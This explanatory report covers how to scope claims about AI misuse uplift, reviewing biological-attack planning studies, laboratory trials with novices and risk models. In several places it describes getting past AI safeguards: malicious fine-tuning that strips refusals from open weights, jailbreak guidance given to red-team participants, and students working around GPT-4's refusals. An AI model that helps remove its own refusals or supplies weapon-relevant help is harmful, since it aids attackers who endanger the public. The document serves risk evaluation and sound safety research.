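# Stating the attacker, the access and the safeguards in claims about AI misuse risk

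## What a claim about AI misuse risk has to specify

Before releasing a model, AI developers test whether it would help someone commit a serious crime, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. They describe these tests in a model report (also called a system card or model card), the safety document that accompanies the release. A typical summary of the result is "This model provides no meaningful uplift." Uplift is how much using the model raises an attacker's chance of success. Developers rely on the result when they decide whether to release a model and how heavily to protect it.

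Someone who reads only that sentence can't tell who the attacker was, how much they could already do, whether they had a chat window or their own copy of the model, or whether anyone had switched off the refusals. Even the word "uplift" is used in conflicting ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments that give an AI model to some participants and withhold it from others, lists several of these uses. RAND, an American research institute, uses the word for any gain in human performance. The UK AI Security Institute uses it with bad actors and real-world harm in mind. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the change from one model version to the next.

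A claim about AI misuse risk becomes checkable once it states the attacker, the access level, the deployment surface, the safeguard condition, the baseline, the outcome measured and the date. A claim that states all seven is a scoped claim.

### The attacker

Security researchers describe attackers, or threat actors, by their skill, resources and number, usually as novices, experts, organised groups or states. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides them more finely, into five tiers for cyberattacks and four for biology. The biology tiers range from a person with basic science training to a state weapons programme.

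*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into tiers by what they can do to the model. Ordinary users run bypass tools that others have published, skilled developers retrain a model on modest hardware, professional teams rebuild whole systems around it, and well-resourced actors have roughly the means of a model developer. A person's tier need not match their skill at the crime. A virologist may not know how to retrain a model, and a machine-learning engineer may have no laboratory experience. The tiers also overlap, because once a professional team has removed a model's refusals and published the result, anybody can download it.

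### Access, and the safeguards that survive it

Access level means what the user can do with the model. Developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests (refusal training), scan requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, monitor accounts, and vet users. The access level determines which of these protections still work.

| Access level | What the user can do | Safeguards that still act |
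|---|---|---|
| Chat | Type requests into the developer's own product | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, account bans |
| API (a connection for other software) | Send requests automatically and build tools around the model | The same, though the developer sees less of the final use |
| Fine-tuning service | Train the hosted model further on their own data | Classifiers, monitoring and bans; refusal training may not survive |
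| Vetted access | Use a hosted model after an identity or purpose check, sometimes with looser refusals | Vetting, monitoring, bans |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Refusal training until somebody removes it, and gaps left in the training data |
| Stolen weights | The same, for the thief and anyone the thief supplies | The same as for open weights |

The biggest difference in access is whether the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer can then neither monitor how the model is used nor take it back. The weights still carry the effects of refusal training, but Tse and colleagues cite work in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid it.

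Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, though not perfectly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans. Other researchers fine-tuned it on 110 such viruses and restored a modest ability.

Users have trained away refusals in hosted models through fine-tuning services, even though the developers never released the weights. Calling a model "closed" therefore doesn't describe access precisely enough.

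The deployment surface is the product through which the attacker reaches the model, including any tools the product offers. The same model can power a plain chat window or an agent that browses the web and runs code. Scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, call tools and work through many steps, can make a system more capable than the bare model. According to Chan and colleagues, it can also lead the model to give help that it would otherwise have withheld.

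### Safeguards off, safeguards on, and effort

Evaluators often test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, to learn what the model is able to do. Testing the released product instead shows what a user will get out of it while the safeguards hold. Both tests are useful, but a result is hard to interpret if the developer doesn't say which version produced it.

How hard the evaluator tried to bring out the model's full capability matters just as much. This effort, called elicitation, can involve better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and more computing. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on a simulated corporate network in which AI agents kept improving, without levelling off, as their budget grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A model that fails all ten attempts at one budget may succeed at a larger one. For open-weight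 models, elicitation has to include malicious fine-tuning, which is further training that removes refusals or adds harmful skills. Tse and colleagues argue that ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on the worst case.

### Baseline and outcome

The baseline is what the attacker has without the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a test design for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gives its comparison group a traditional search engine. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) assumes attackers who use little or no AI. Keeping AI out of the baseline gets harder every year. Search engines now build AI into their results, and participants can open a chatbot at home after the session, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for model reports, warns. In both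 cases, the comparison group gets some AI help, which reduces the measured uplift.

Information can also be on the internet without an attacker finding it. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that typing one question and getting a synthesised answer differs starkly from "trying and probably failing" to assemble the pieces oneself. The baseline therefore depends on how often the attacker would have succeeded with public information, not just on whether the information is public.

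A claim also has to define success. Studies have measured correct answers, written plans, laboratory steps and simulated break-ins, none of which is a completed attack. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of stages, in which the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. In an invented example, a model raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 50% to 100%, while the combined chance for the physical stages stays at 0.1%. The chance of overall success doubles but remains very small, rising from 0.05% to 0.1%.

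This can understate the risk, because some stages have several routes through them. If an attacker can try three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 27%.

### Uplift as a difference

With the conditions named, uplift has a simple formula:

U = P(success | attacker, model, access, surface, safeguards) − P(success | same attacker, baseline)

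P(success | …) is the chance of success given the conditions after the bar. The attacker with the model also has the baseline tools.

"No uplift" can mean that U is about zero for every attacker, at every access level, on every surface, with the safeguards on or off, which a single counterexample would disprove. It can also mean that U was about zero in the one combination tested, which is the reading an experiment supports. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* accordingly treats a single study's finding as informative about one specific configuration, not about AI in general.

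Some results apply beyond the conditions tested. If a helpful-only model with good tools and a patient evaluator doesn't help experts, the same model with refusals on and worse tools is unlikely to help them, which is a reason to test worst-case conditions first. But a model that doesn't help experts with refusals on and poor tools might still help them without those limits. Results for one kind of attacker also don't carry over to another, because a novice may badly need an explanation that is of no use to an expert.

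A claim about "meaningful" uplift also has to specify how much uplift counts as meaningful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer's policy for using "material uplift" as its threshold without defining how much is material. Without a number, an inconclusive result from a small study can be mistaken for a reassuring one. Suppose 2 of 20 people in a trial succeed without the model and 4 of 20 succeed with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but by the usual approximation the data are consistent with anything from a 12-percentage-point fall in the success rate to a 32-point rise.

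Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore ask researchers to use equivalence testing, which means fixing in advance the smallest effect that would matter and showing that the true effect is smaller. A scoped claim that is specific enough for a reader to dispute might read like this (again invented): "In March 2026, biology graduates using the chat product, with web search on and refusals off, produced workable plans no more often than graduates with a search engine alone, to within five percentage points."

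### Who gains, how often they try, and how much harm follows

Even a correct figure for U applies to only one attempt by one kind of attacker. The risk also depends on how many attackers of that kind there are, which varies enormously between kinds. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Chance without the model | Chance with it | Rise (percentage points) | Ratio | Extra successes |
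|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.1 | 11 | 1 |
| Experts | 10 | 40% | 50% | 10 | 1.25 | 1 |

Novices look like the greater concern when uplift is measured as a ratio (relative uplift), and experts do when it is measured as a difference (absolute uplift). The two groups have equal numbers of extra successes. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparison between tasks measured on different scales. The ratio is undefined when the attacker had no chance of success beforehand, because the denominator is zero, and they treat that case as a warning flag for a new capability. The difference is still defined in that case, and it can be converted into a count of attacks by multiplication.

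*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models lone individuals who try to start an epidemic, with and without a future AI system that coaches them in laboratory work and planning. It estimates that the system would raise the share able to make a virus in a laboratory from about 20% to 40% among biologists with doctorates and laboratory training, from 1% to 11% among science and engineering graduates, and from 0.1% to 1% among everyone else. The biologists gain the most in percentage points but the least as a ratio, and there are only about 150,000 of them, compared with some 20 million graduates.

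In this model, the share of people who would try also doubles in both of the less skilled groups, which the formula for U does not capture. Multiplying the central estimates shows that, before anyone is caught, biologists make up about half of the capable people who would try without AI, while graduates make up roughly two thirds with it. Expected deaths across all classes rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These estimates are judgements with very wide ranges (146 to 35,000 for the starting figure), and they assume no new protections.

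The invented table still leaves out severity. Anterola and colleagues define expected harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, and then subtract the same product for the baseline. If a novice's success does 10 units of harm and an expert group's does 10,000, the novices' one extra success adds 10 units. If the experts' uplift were 0.1 percentage points instead of 10, their ten attempts would yield an average of 0.01 extra successes, which would add 100 units. That is ten times the novices' total, even though most people would call a 0.1-point rise negligible.

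A small uplift to an already capable group can matter. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures each attacker on a ladder with some rungs already in place. A novice who gains two rungs may remain far from the top, while a laboratory or a state may need only one more to reach it. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that states may gain less in relative terms but can do more with modest help.

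It is not certain that skilled attackers gain less in relative terms. In the risk models of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the attacker's level did not correlate strongly with the ratio. Experiments won't settle the question for the most capable groups. By the standard rule for sample sizes, a trial able to detect a rise from 40% to 40.1% would need nearly four million participants in each arm. Claims about these groups therefore have to rest on argument and observed misuse.

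The access level affects every other part of the claim because it determines how many people can try to misuse the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public API access to a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year, almost three quarters of it from low-skilled attacks in bulk. Restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring that harm below $1 billion. The dollar figures are unreliable because they rest largely on the researchers' own guesses and leave out any help that AI gives to defenders. Even so, whether a model's risk is acceptable still depends on who can access it.

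### Marginal risk

Uplift concerns an attacker. Marginal risk concerns a release: it is the risk that the release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea for open models, in a debate where one side pointed to dangerous text that a model could produce and the other replied that the same text was on the internet. Their framework asks an analyst to:

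1. name the threat, including the attackers and their resources;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defences that exist already;
4. show what the open model adds, given that risk and those defences;
5. judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Applied to two cases, the framework gave opposite answers. For automated searches for software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in early 2024, since attackers and defenders both had such tools already. For faked sexual images of real people they judged it considerable. Open image models made the work much easier than Photoshop did, users could get round the guardrails, and real victims already existed. (Most of the earlier studies they reviewed had skipped at least one step.)

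An analyst can compare open release with the world as it stands or with an API release of the same model. The second comparison requires assessing how well the API's protections work. The choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. For example, a model may give a novice substantial uplift over a search engine but add almost no marginal risk, because an equally capable model is already free to download.

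It is sound not to blame one release for what another has done, but comparing each release only with the one before lets small increases in risk add up. If ten releases each add half a percentage point to an attacker's chances, each increase can seem negligible, but together they add five points. Tse and colleagues raise this problem and want developers to review the running total periodically. A fixed baseline avoids it, and OpenAI's threshold for biological threats uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

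### Why a claim expires

Every term in the formula changes over time. Developers add tools to a product or retrain the model behind it, and Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change in training, architecture, tools or release mode. Users get better at prompting. The baseline also changes, which can lower measured uplift even as the danger increases. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts worry gaps in evaluation and in biological data make it harder to set credible baselines and track change over time.

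In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. They stated that their judgement assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026, Anterola and colleagues could cite a system of AI agents credited with finding 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Because this was research rather than crime, it doesn't refute the earlier judgement, but it does reopen the question of whether the assumptions still hold. Readers can ask that question only because the original paper stated its assumptions.

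A developer that finds its claim about a hosted model out of date can tighten the safeguards or withdraw access. It can do neither once it has released a model's weights, so the claim it makes at release has to cover whatever tools and fine-tuning methods people use on those weights years later.

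## The 2024 attack-planning studies that found no significant uplift

In January 2024, within a week of each other, RAND and OpenAI published experiments in which people worked on biological attacks on paper, some with a chatbot and some without. Neither found a statistically significant difference between the groups, and much of the press reported that AI added little or nothing to the danger. Both experiments used 2023 models that developers have since replaced, so the results don't show how much a 2026 model would help, but they set the pattern for later "no significant uplift" headlines.

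### RAND's red teams

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 45 researchers play non-state attackers in teams of three. Twelve of the fifteen teams made up the main comparison. Each was supposed to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. The teams worked on four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet and a different chatbot each. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks on a written plan.

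The researchers didn't name the two chatbots, which were available in summer 2023. Both had their normal refusals on, though every team received some guidance on jailbreaking (wording requests to get around refusals). Nobody tested a fine-tuned model or one without guardrails.

Four biology experts and four security experts then rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan's viability score was the geometric mean of its biology and security ratings (the square root of their product), so a plan with uneven ratings scored lower than a balanced plan with the same average. For example, ratings of 5 and 1 give 2.2, while two ratings of 3 give 3.

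The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a chatbot 3.30. The p-value for the difference was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No team wrote a plan good enough to carry out.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack lay beyond the models' "capability frontier". That wording is hard to accept given their own chat logs. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web. The other answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its claims and collecting answers in small pieces. One of its teams was pleased with the information it got but received the lowest score of the twelve. The experiment was a fair test of two products with their refusals on, but it couldn't distinguish what the models were unable to do from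 what they declined to do, as a claim about capability requires.

The three remaining teams all used a chatbot and worked on the same scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25, both among the three lowest results. These low scores don't show that chatbots fail to help novices, because no equally inexperienced team worked with the internet alone to provide a baseline for calculating uplift.

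The same gap affects the third team, whose members were skilled at jailbreaking. It got the highest score, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the chatbot. Only four experts rated its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers concluded that who was on a team appeared to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. With so few teams, differences between their members could easily hide a real effect of the chatbot.

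### OpenAI's two versions of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment with people working alone. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4.

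Every participant answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The median participant took about three hours. OpenAI barred the internet-only half from using any generative AI, including the AI features of search engines. The other half also had GPT-4, but without its browsing or data-analysis tools.

The experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version of the time, gpt-4-0613, which could refuse them. An automated text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts'. The students spent what OpenAI called a "non-trivial" amount of time trying to get around the refusals.

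Graders who didn't know which answers came from GPT-4 users scored each one from 1 to 10 for accuracy (the key steps) and completeness (the details needed to carry them out). They gave no credit for a step if the participant had missed an earlier one it depended on.

| Group | GPT-4 version | Average rise in accuracy | Average rise in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research-only, without refusals | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
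| Students | Standard, with refusals | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

None of these differences passed OpenAI's test of statistical significance. Participants with GPT-4 weren't faster, and they didn't find the tasks easier.

The expert and student rows in the table differ in both the people and the model, so the experts' apparently larger gain from AI may not be due to their expertise. The students might have gained as much if GPT-4 had answered all their questions. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have had to test students with the research-only model or experts with the standard one. OpenAI also warned against comparing the groups because its students were older and better educated than it had intended, with a median age of 25.

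OpenAI had good security reasons for not giving students an unrestricted model, but as a result the experiment has no data on novices using a model without refusals. Anyone who downloads open weights and removes the refusals has such a model.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

A non-significant result from a small study, such as the invented trial with 20 people in each group, can be as consistent with a sizeable effect as with no effect. A confidence interval shows this by giving the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data.

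The figures that Mouton and colleagues published imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, which on the study's scale still means a plan with multiple flaws. The data therefore support the finding that the plans were poor more strongly than the finding that chatbots made no difference to them. If the researchers had decided in advance that a gain of half a point would matter, they could not have ruled it out.

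They were open about this, estimating that their sample could detect a change of about one point and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Near the end of the report they wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The numbers support this statement, but not the much stronger one about the capability frontier in their key findings.

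With about 25 people in each half of each group, OpenAI could likewise detect only very large effects, but it summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift". "At most" should describe the top of the range of plausible values, which for experts extends above the best estimate of 0.88. OpenAI also acknowledged that it didn't know how large a rise would be dangerous, so "mild" is undefined. Matthew Walsh (2024) pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, with many more participants, the same score differences could have been statistically significant in either study.

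### Marcus's criticism of the threshold

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI's expert result should have counted as significant even with the existing sample. OpenAI had tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, or 50 comparisons. At the usual cut-off of p < 0.05, 50 tests of a useless tool would produce two or three false positives on average. OpenAI guarded against this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.001 in this case.

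Marcus replied that researchers need this correction when they search through many possible effects without a clear hypothesis. He argued that this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and that one test would have answered it. OpenAI had conceded in a footnote that the difference would be significant if it assessed only total accuracy and made no correction. The result reported in the headlines therefore depended on a choice of analysis that few readers would have known about.

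Marcus has the better case on the main question. The correction suits the task-by-task comparisons, but its stricter cut-off makes missed dangers more likely, and OpenAI itself wrote that in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. Still, it is easier to call total accuracy the obvious test after seeing the results. Naming the main test before collecting the data would have avoided the dispute, and Marcus asked for a larger follow-up study that named its main test in advance. OpenAI does not appear to have answered him publicly.

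Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI had treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern. On one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with 1 of 25 without it, which Marcus read as a fourfold increase. With counts this small, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from a 4-percentage-point fall to a 28-point rise.

Marcus also noted that more experts reached that score with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 half happened to include slightly better biologists, it would tend to come out ahead every time. When Marcus concluded that non-experts were the lesser worry, he didn't mention that the students' model had been refusing their questions.

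### How the conditions dropped out

The institutions began to drop the conditions in their own publicity. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a newsletter item, says the results suggest that today's language models "do not increase the operational risk of a biological attack by a nonstate actor". This specifies the attacker and, roughly, the date, but omits that the teams used only two models, that the models' refusal safeguards were on, and that the study was too small to detect a gain of less than about a point. It also presents a finding about written plans as a finding about attacks.

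DailyAI (2024), a news site, gives the title of RAND's press release as "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack", which generalizes from two chatbots to all current AI. DailyAI also told readers that ChatGPT wouldn't tell them anything they couldn't already Google, although the researchers had never said whether ChatGPT was one of the models. RAND is more careful in the study's abstract, which says that using existing models "did not measurably change the risk". The word "measurably" at least suggests that the result depends on how sensitive the measurement was.

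A scoped version of the finding would be longer but would still fit in a press release: "In summer 2023, three-person research teams spent up to 80 hours per member planning attacks. Teams using one of two chatbots with refusals on scored somewhere between 1.2 points lower and 0.8 points higher, on a 9-point scale, than teams with the internet alone."

OpenAI's result changed in similar ways when others reported it. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported "negligible additional risk that a malefactor could build a biological weapon". The participants had only answered written questions, and OpenAI had stated that information alone isn't enough to create a threat. Walsh made the same objection to both institutions' own summaries, saying each might be overstated because the studies tested only planning or access to information. Later trials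 tested hands-on laboratory work.

Gizmodo reported that participants had the research-only GPT-4, without separating the experts from the students. This mistake makes the students' 0.25-point rise look like a measurement of what beginners gain from a model without refusals, which nobody had measured.

People who cite an old result also easily omit its date. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that flawed safety assessments may have created a false sense of security. They dispute the importance such assessments give to tacit knowledge, which people can supposedly acquire only through practice. RAND published this paper too, less than two years after saying in its newsletter that language models did not increase the risk. The newer paper relies on case studies and does not repeat the experiment, so it doesn't overturn the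 2024 scores. But anyone who now cites RAND for the view that AI adds no biological risk has to say which year's models they mean.

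## The 2026 laboratory trial with novices

The 2024 studies covered only written plans, so they left open whether someone with a chatbot could do the physical work. In summer 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this with 153 novices in a working laboratory. In February 2026 it reported that 5.2% of the people with AI had completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The same month, a separate team reported that AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems at a computer. Both findings can be true because the studies tested the same class of attacker, novices, on different tasks.

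### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, set five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its known genetic sequence. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The first was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring an amount of RNA.

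Nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques could take part. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so some already knew some biology. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try again as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

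The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. They blocked the first group's access to AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Only four of the 76 later reported using AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

The AI group could choose freely among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start of the trial, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended.

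The models ran without safety classifiers, which isn't the same as using helpful-only models, since a model without classifiers can still be trained to refuse. But refusals probably mattered less than in the 2024 studies because participants were asking about harmless materials. Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on using AI, which used general examples rather than ones from the study's tasks.

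### Nine completions

Hong and colleagues had named their main outcome in advance: completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it and five without. The table gives the success rates that Active Site published in its own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
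| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

With nine completions in total, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the main result, as Active Site acknowledges. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

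The researchers had expected far more people to finish, and planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Outside forecasts were also too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues give the forecasts as 12% without AI and 27% with it.

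Whether the trial refuted those forecasts depends on how one measures uplift. The forecasters expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, a rise of 15 percentage points. The usual approximation, which is rough with so few successes, gives a range from a 9-point fall to a 6-point rise, so a 15-point rise is very unlikely. However, the forecast ratio of 27 to 12, or 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval for the ratio. The forecasters clearly misjudged how hard the tasks were, but the trial can't show that they misjudged how much AI would multiply a novice's chance of success.

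Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people succeeded, their trial had about 36% statistical power to detect a doubling of the odds. This means that if an effect of that size were real, the trial would have missed it nearly two times in three. By the standard rule for sample sizes, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take more than 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

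An earlier, much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the same problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it.

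One group's success rate was three times the other's, but if AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about half the time. With five people in each group, the number of successes would have to differ by at least four to be statistically significant on a standard test. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which made the comparison even less clear.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal significance testing doesn't suit this kind of study and that researchers should record in detail where people fail. They also recommended tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any help shows up clearly. The Active Site trial came close to that condition, and its outcome shows the drawback of such hard tasks. They will reveal AI that makes success routine, but if the help is more modest, almost everyone fails with or without it, leaving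 hardly any successes to compare.

### The estimate of 1.4 times per task

Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The model allows for differences in participants' skill and in how much AI helps with each task. It also assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the estimate for a task with few successes draws partly on results from the other tasks. They used the model to predict how much AI would help with a new task of the same general kind.

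The estimate is that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, and about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. (The upper end happens to match that of the confidence interval for the main outcome, but the two come from separate calculations.)

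People who are good at one laboratory task tend to be good at others, so this figure shouldn't be multiplied across tasks. If three tasks were independent, a gain of 1.4 times on each would make someone 2.7 times as likely to complete them all. The statistical model's estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The pooled estimate is weaker evidence than the main outcome in one respect, because the researchers added it after seeing how few people had finished. But other versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled figures, and the participants' partial progress also supports the estimate. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on all but the final step of assembling DNA.

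The strongest sign that AI helped with a single task was in keeping cells alive, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues treated this as significant and did not correct for testing four tasks separately. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI applied in 2024 would have lowered the cut-off to 0.0125, and the result would not have been significant. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI probably helped a little, but it doesn't establish how much or that the help let more people finish.

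### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied work that people can do entirely on a computer ("in silico"). The team, from the company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered many multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long design or coding task, with or without AI.

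| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 laboratory novices | 57 biology novices |
| Main models | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, later GPT-5 | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, later Claude Opus 4 |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off | Present, but rarely an obstacle according to participants |
| Time | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
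| Success | Physical products that passed tests | Correct answers and designs |
| Result | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the uplift is very unlikely to be due to chance. Four of the eight problem sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four.

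The comparison between novices with AI and experts is less dramatic than it sounds. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for example, people troubleshoot laboratory experiments by picking out every correct statement from a list. Experts averaged 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, so both groups got most of the questions wrong. The novices' scores on multiple-choice tests like this one come from only ten people. The experts also had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so a novice who took longer would have had an advantage unrelated to AI.

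The models scored higher on their own than the novices did using them. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score 55% to 61% on the same test when they answer alone. Some of that gap is because these models are newer, but Zhang and colleagues also found that the models in their own study often outperformed the people using them. The novices asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

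Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, even though the models had safeguards. These are self-reports from people solving test problems. They suggest that refusals seldom stop people from getting answers to technical questions of this kind, but they don't show how the same models would respond to someone who openly asked for help with a weapon.

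AI helped a lot here but little in the laboratory, partly because a novice at a computer can pass on the model's whole answer, while a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out the advice. A wrong choice of material may also not show until days later. The scoring differs too. Each correct answer adds to a test score, but the trial's main outcome counted anyone who didn't produce the virus as a failure, even if they had kept cells alive and assembled the DNA.

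The internet was also a stronger alternative to AI in the laboratory. Both groups there named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Video is good for showing people how to hold a pipette or recognise healthy cells, so the internet-only group already had decent teaching for the manual work, and a chatbot that mostly produces text had less to add.

Finally, the participants in the two studies may have differed in their skill with AI, even though both groups could be called novices in biology. Some of Zhang and colleagues' novices had experience testing language models or writing prompts. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault.

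### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

A popular explanation for the laboratory result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill they can't get from a chatbot's description of a procedure. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera similarly argues that AI helps substantially with sourcing materials, while the later steps remain physical and manual.

The trial's results don't fit this explanation neatly. The AI group had its largest lead in percentage points on keeping cells alive, which takes sterile technique and the ability to spot unhealthy cells, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. The group had no lead on assembling DNA, which depends much more on information because participants had to work out which fragments and materials to use.

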